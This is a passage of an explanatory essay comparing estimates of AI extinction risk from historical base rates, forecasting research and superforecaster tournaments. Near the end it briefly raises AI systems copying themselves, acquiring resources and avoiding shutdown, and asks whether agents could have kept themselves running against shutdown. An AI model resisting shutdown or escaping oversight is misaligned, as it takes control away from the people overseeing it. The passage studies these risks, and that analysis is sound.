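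The range he printed for existing AI systems must be wrong, because its upper end, 0.104%, is below one of the averages beside it. That number matches his ten-year estimate, so he probably copied it into the wrong row. The correct upper end is probably about 0.52%, which is fifty times his highest annual figure. His estimates for existing systems deserve little weight anyway, because he had at most a few dozen fatal incidents to extrapolate from and none of the curves he tried fitted them.

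The figures for defective products vary most, from a high of the share of car models that manufacturers recall within fifty years to a low of the chance of dying from recalled meat, about 2 in 10 billion. Neither is a natural measure of how often an AI system would go disastrously wrong.

### Two ways to average them

Freitas-Groff averaged the extinction estimates in two ways. The weighted arithmetic mean was 3.75%, more than a hundred times the weighted geometric mean of 0.032%.

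The arithmetic mean adds the estimates and divides by how many there are. The geometric mean multiplies them and takes a root, which gives very small numbers far more influence. Freitas-Groff applied it to odds, which makes little difference when the chances are small. Suppose one class implies a 10% risk and another a risk of 0.001%. The arithmetic mean is 5% and the geometric mean is about 0.1%. If the smaller estimate is then corrected to 0.00001%, the arithmetic mean stays at 5%, but the geometric mean drops to about 0.01%.

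The arithmetic mean is the better way to combine the estimates here, because the uncertainty is mainly about which class AI belongs to. Forecasters often use the geometric mean of odds, but they use it to combine several people's judgements of one event. If a doctor thinks a patient is equally likely to have either of two diseases, one that kills 10% of patients and one that kills 0.001%, the patient's risk of death is about 5%. That risk would barely change if the milder disease turned out to be even less deadly.

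The weights therefore matter a lot, since a class with a high estimate can dominate the total. Freitas-Groff gave the most weight to the species class. With equal weights, the arithmetic means of the five classes would average 2.6%, or 1.6% without the species class. Using only the comparison with other proposed causes of extinction would give 0.005%.

Freitas-Groff concluded that the reference classes were compatible with a risk in the single digits or low double digits of percent. Only the extinction of large animals supported a much higher risk, so anyone who thinks human extinction is more likely than not has to rely heavily on that comparison or on arguments from outside the reference classes. He also thought the results were a reason not to dismiss the danger as a tiny chance of an enormous loss, because several classes gave risks that are not tiny.

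His estimates of how much AI would control were far higher, from 5% to 60% of resources, with means of about 16% and 26%. Several inventions have transformed the world, while none has killed everyone. But control in his sense need not be bad for people. His sixth class consists of governments and corporations, which he treats as a sort of superhuman intelligence. It includes the figure that corporations hold 54% of the world's assets, but people own those corporations. The figure therefore measures how much would depend on AI, not the chance that people would lose control of it.

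### Catastrophes since 1500

Humanity has never gone extinct, but it has suffered enough smaller catastrophes for researchers to count them. Jacob Steinhardt, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, did so in *Analyzing the Historical Rate of Catastrophes*. He combined Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and found 85 events that each killed at least 0.1% of the people then alive. Seventeen killed at least 1% in less than a decade. Eight of those were famines, five were wars and four were epidemics.

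Eleven of the seventeen catastrophes happened after 1500, a rate of about 2% a year. Steinhardt also noticed that catastrophes were rarer in proportion to their severity, so one ten times as deadly was about a tenth as common. If that pattern holds, a catastrophe that kills 10% of humanity has about a 0.2% chance of happening each year, or about 5% over 25 years.

If the pattern extended to events that kill everyone, the chance of one would be 0.02% a year, or 1% in fifty years. Steinhardt rightly does not extend it that far, since the last survivors of a war or plague are harder to kill than the first victims. Still, 1% is almost 200 times Freitas-Groff's average for other proposed causes of extinction. Both figures come from thinking about wars, diseases and natural disasters.

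The record also has gaps. The apparent rate of catastrophes jumps in the 1500s and again in the 1900s, even for famines, which better farming should have made rarer. Steinhardt suspects that people failed to record many earlier catastrophes. Catastrophes have also been much less common since about 1960, so the long-run average may overstate the current risk if the causes of that decline persist.

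Steinhardt expects AI to add another 10 percentage points to the 5% risk over 25 years. This number is a personal judgement, not a result of his count, though it rests partly on how past catastrophes reached their scale. He found that their causes, including the causes of animal extinctions, either began on a huge scale or had a way of reaching one. Diseases and invasive species spread by copying themselves, and armies spread through coordination. AI systems can copy themselves and might learn to coordinate in larger groups than people can. But Steinhardt also notes that no earlier technology has caused a catastrophe of this size by itself.

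Comparing AI with past inventions that share specific features with it is a better use of history than grouping it with inventions in general, because it explains which inventions should worry people. But the shared features may not be enough to cause a disaster. Computer viruses, for example, have copied themselves since the 1980s and have killed very few people.

### The dispute over the "outside view"

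Freitas-Groff and Steinhardt both recommend starting with past cases and then adjusting, which forecasters call taking the outside view. The psychologist Daniel Kahneman often explained it with a story about a school textbook that he and his colleagues were writing in Israel. They guessed that they would finish in about two years. Then one of them recalled that about 40% of similar teams had never finished, and that the rest had taken seven to ten years. The book took eight years, so the records of other teams were a much better guide than the team's own plans.

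The method gained credibility from the Good Judgment Project, in which thousands of volunteers forecast world events in a tournament sponsored by a US intelligence agency. According to AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, the organisers picked the best 2% each year and called them superforecasters. They also ran a randomised trial of a one-hour training course and found that it made people moderately more accurate. Because the course covered probability and common biases as well as the outside view, the trial cannot show how much the outside view contributed.

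Kokotajlo had studied this research and urged people worried about AI to use the outside view far more, but by 2021 he had changed his mind about the phrase. He had heard people use it to mean extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts, correcting a bias by guesswork, or feeling that a prediction was too strange to be true. He guessed that only about a fifth of the uses he came across involved a reference class. He proposed dropping the phrase and naming the actual method, because the good evidence for using reference classes was leading people to trust other methods that nobody had tested in the same way.

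He did not object to reference classes. One reader agreed that people often gave such arguments too much weight, but thought it was better to say so than to ban a phrase. The reader also suggested saying "an outside view" instead of "the outside view", because there is always more than one.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has written about the dangers of AI for more than twenty years, expected people to keep doing the same thing under the new name. They would choose a class that gave the answer they wanted, call this good forecasting practice and leave the burden of proof to everyone else. Under a test he proposed, an argument is merely an analogy when the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. Predicting this year's late Christmas parcels from last year's passes easily, but predicting from five historical events that happen to share an outcome usually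 fails.

The test catches some bad arguments, but a loose enough class can pass it. Freitas-Groff's other proposed causes of extinction include both a gamma-ray burst and a terrorist's virus. AI may differ less from the virus than the virus does from the burst, but that does not make the average across these causes a good estimate for AI. Another reader pointed out that even the parcels example requires someone to judge that this year resembles the last ten.

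Forecasters call it reference class tennis when each side keeps naming the class of past cases that suits it. Freitas-Groff thinks the problem is real but tolerable, because some classes are more plausible than others and laying them all out shows which one a person needs for a high or a low estimate. His own results support him to some extent, since they show how much a very high estimate depends on the large animals. Forecasters in ordinary tournaments also choose among many classes and still do well, but they find out within months whether they chose badly, and nobody has had that feedback on forecasts about a superintelligence.

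### Eight conflicts and their analogies

Green and Armstrong tested whether structured analogies improved forecasts before they used the method to judge global warming. In *Structured analogies for forecasting* (2007), they asked experts to predict decisions in eight real conflicts. In one, artists had occupied a museum to demand financial support from their government. In another, a country had threatened to bomb its neighbour's new dam. The researchers disguised the conflicts and offered three to six possible decisions for each, so random guesses would have been right about 28% of the time.

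Each expert who used the method listed as many similar past conflicts as possible, rated how closely each resembled the target, and matched each outcome to one of the possible decisions. An administrator turned this information into a forecast, so that the expert could not describe several analogies and then ignore them.

Experts who used only their own judgement were right 32% of the time, barely better than guessing. Those who used structured analogies were right 46% of the time, rising to 60% when they had thought of at least two analogies and had direct experience of the closest one. Working with other people did not improve accuracy.

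Green and Armstrong (2004), in *Value of expertise for forecasting decisions in conflicts*, collected 106 forecasts from experts using unaided judgement and 169 from novices. The experts were right 32% of the time, or in about 34 forecasts. These are reasonable numbers of forecasts, but they concern only eight events. When a dozen experts all misjudge the same event, their errors should count as closer to one mistake than twelve.

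The 60% figure may mislead for other reasons too. Experts probably had two analogies and direct experience more often for familiar kinds of conflict, such as pay disputes, which may also be easier to predict. The group must also have been smaller than the full set. If it contained 25 forecasts, for example, 15 correct ones would be compatible with a true accuracy of about 41% to 77%, which includes the method's overall 46%. Researchers who compare several subgroups will also usually find one that did unusually well by luck.

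General expertise probably does not explain the result. *Elusive Conflict Experts* quotes the earlier study's finding that experienced experts were no more accurate than inexperienced ones when they used unaided judgement. The experts' confidence was not a reliable sign of accuracy either. INFORMS's *Don’t Trust Experts’ Forecasts, O.R. Study Says* reports that they were right in 28% of the 68 forecasts they felt sure of and 41% of the 35 they felt unsure of.

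The rise from 32% to 46% is decent evidence that listing and rating analogies works better than picking one from memory. But the method was still wrong more often than right, even though the questions had a short list of possible answers and there were many earlier disputes to compare. Green found that people who acted out the roles of the opposing sides predicted about 62% of decisions correctly, so thinking through what each party would want to do may be more useful than remembering what other parties did. Experts on AI also lack the best subgroup's advantage, because nobody alive has direct experience of historical cases such as the conquest of Mexico.

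### What superforecasters and AI experts expected

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose founders include Philip Tetlock of the Good Judgment Project, compared superforecasters with specialists in a tournament from June to October 2022. Participants estimated the danger to humanity from AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other causes. The median superforecaster gave AI a 0.38% chance of causing human extinction by 2100, while the median AI expert gave it 3%. For a catastrophe in which AI killed at least a tenth of humanity within five years, their estimates were 2.1% and 12%. Few participants changed their minds, despite months of discussion and prizes for persuasive arguments.

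One possible explanation was that the participants had hardly understood each other, since AI was only one of many topics. In April and May 2023 the institute therefore brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI to discuss only that topic. In *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe a sceptical group of nine superforecasters and two specialists, and a worried group of eleven specialists. The worried group had been recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and by people in the effective altruism movement, and neither group is representative of its profession.

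Sceptics and worried participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse from which humanity would not recover for a million years. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. The sceptics' forecast rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. By the end, each side could summarise the other's arguments well, so misunderstanding is a poor explanation for the gap.

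Base rates played a large part in the disagreement. Many sceptics argued that the world usually changes slowly, which makes a sudden end to humanity improbable. The worried group pointed out that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often wiped out less intelligent ones, such as the large mammals of most continents. In effect, the sceptics were using the track-record argument and the worried group the encounter argument, and after eight weeks of discussion they still disagreed about which class of past cases AI belonged to. The worried group was also more willing to trust a theoretical argument with many steps.

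The arguments moved opinions very little. Six of the worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of those said they did so because politicians and the public had begun taking notice of AI risk after OpenAI released GPT-4. That news came from outside the project and concerned how people would respond to the danger.

Rosenberg and colleagues also looked for questions that would be answered by 2030 and bring the two sides closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. On average, the answer would narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Questions about the economic effects of AI would narrow it even less. For each group, one of the most informative questions was whether its own members would change their minds. This is either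 because people defer to colleagues or because they expect colleagues to have found good reasons.

Sceptics said they would respond more to real demonstrations of dangerous abilities than to theory. The attack on Hugging Face is partly the kind of evidence they asked for, but it does not show that OpenAI's agents could have kept themselves running if the company had tried to shut them down.

The two groups agreed much more over a longer period. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* gives their median estimates of the chance of a very bad outcome from AI within a thousand years as 30% for the sceptics and 40% for the worried group. Very bad outcomes include extinction, the loss of half the population, or a deep fall in human well-being. 80,000 Hours' *Why experts and forecasters disagree about AI risk* (2024) highlighted this result, which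 weakens the case for citing superforecasters as proof that the fear is unfounded. The sceptics expected that in 2450 AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, while the worried group expected this in 2045. Some sceptics also thought even a 1% risk was far too high.

### Forecasts of progress and forecasts of extinction

By 2025 the institute could check some of the tournament's short-term predictions. Superforecasters and experts had both underestimated how fast AI would improve, superforecasters by more. The median superforecaster had given a 2.3% chance that an AI system would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the median expert had given 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July. Across four tests of AI ability, superforecasters had assigned an average probability of 9.7% to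 the results that occurred, and experts 24.6%.

In *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research...* (2026), the institute concluded that recent test results suggest the median expert on a newer panel is still substantially underestimating progress. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026) reported that, if artificial general intelligence arrives this century, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. A system qualifies only if it outperforms nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation. Superforecasters now give the earlier date, although in 2022 they were slower than experts to expect progress.

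These results are a good reason to distrust both groups when they predict slow progress. The experts gave the Olympiad result almost four times the probability that the superforecasters did. But the institute found no clear link between participants' accuracy on the short-term questions and how much long-term risk they expected, so the experts' better forecast is little reason to trust them more about extinction.

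The 2023 study helps to explain why. A forecast of extinction from powerful AI combines the chance that people build it with the chance that it then causes a catastrophe. Sceptics and worried participants nearly agreed on the first part, with medians of 90% and 88% for the chance that AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically important fields by 2100. Dividing each group's median forecast of catastrophe by these figures gives a rough estimate of the second part, 0.12/90, or 0.13%, for the sceptics and 20/88, or 23%, for the worried group. If the sceptics became certain that powerful AI was coming, their estimate of catastrophe would rise only from 0.12% to 0.13%.

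Faster progress could still affect the second part, because it leaves less time for safety research and new laws. A sceptic who was counting on decades of preparation should worry more after the Olympiad result. How much more depends on whether AI systems will acquire dangerous goals and whether people will notice in time, and a mathematics competition tests neither. The Forecasting Research Institute expects to know by 2030 which group forecast the next few years better, but leaves open how far to trust that group's forecasts for 2100.

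If humanity reaches 2100 without an existential catastrophe from AI, that might still not settle the dispute. The sceptics gave that outcome a probability of 99.88% and the worried group gave it 80%, so the likelihood ratio is only 1.25. Someone who initially found the two forecasts equally credible would end the century about 56% confident in the sceptics' forecast.
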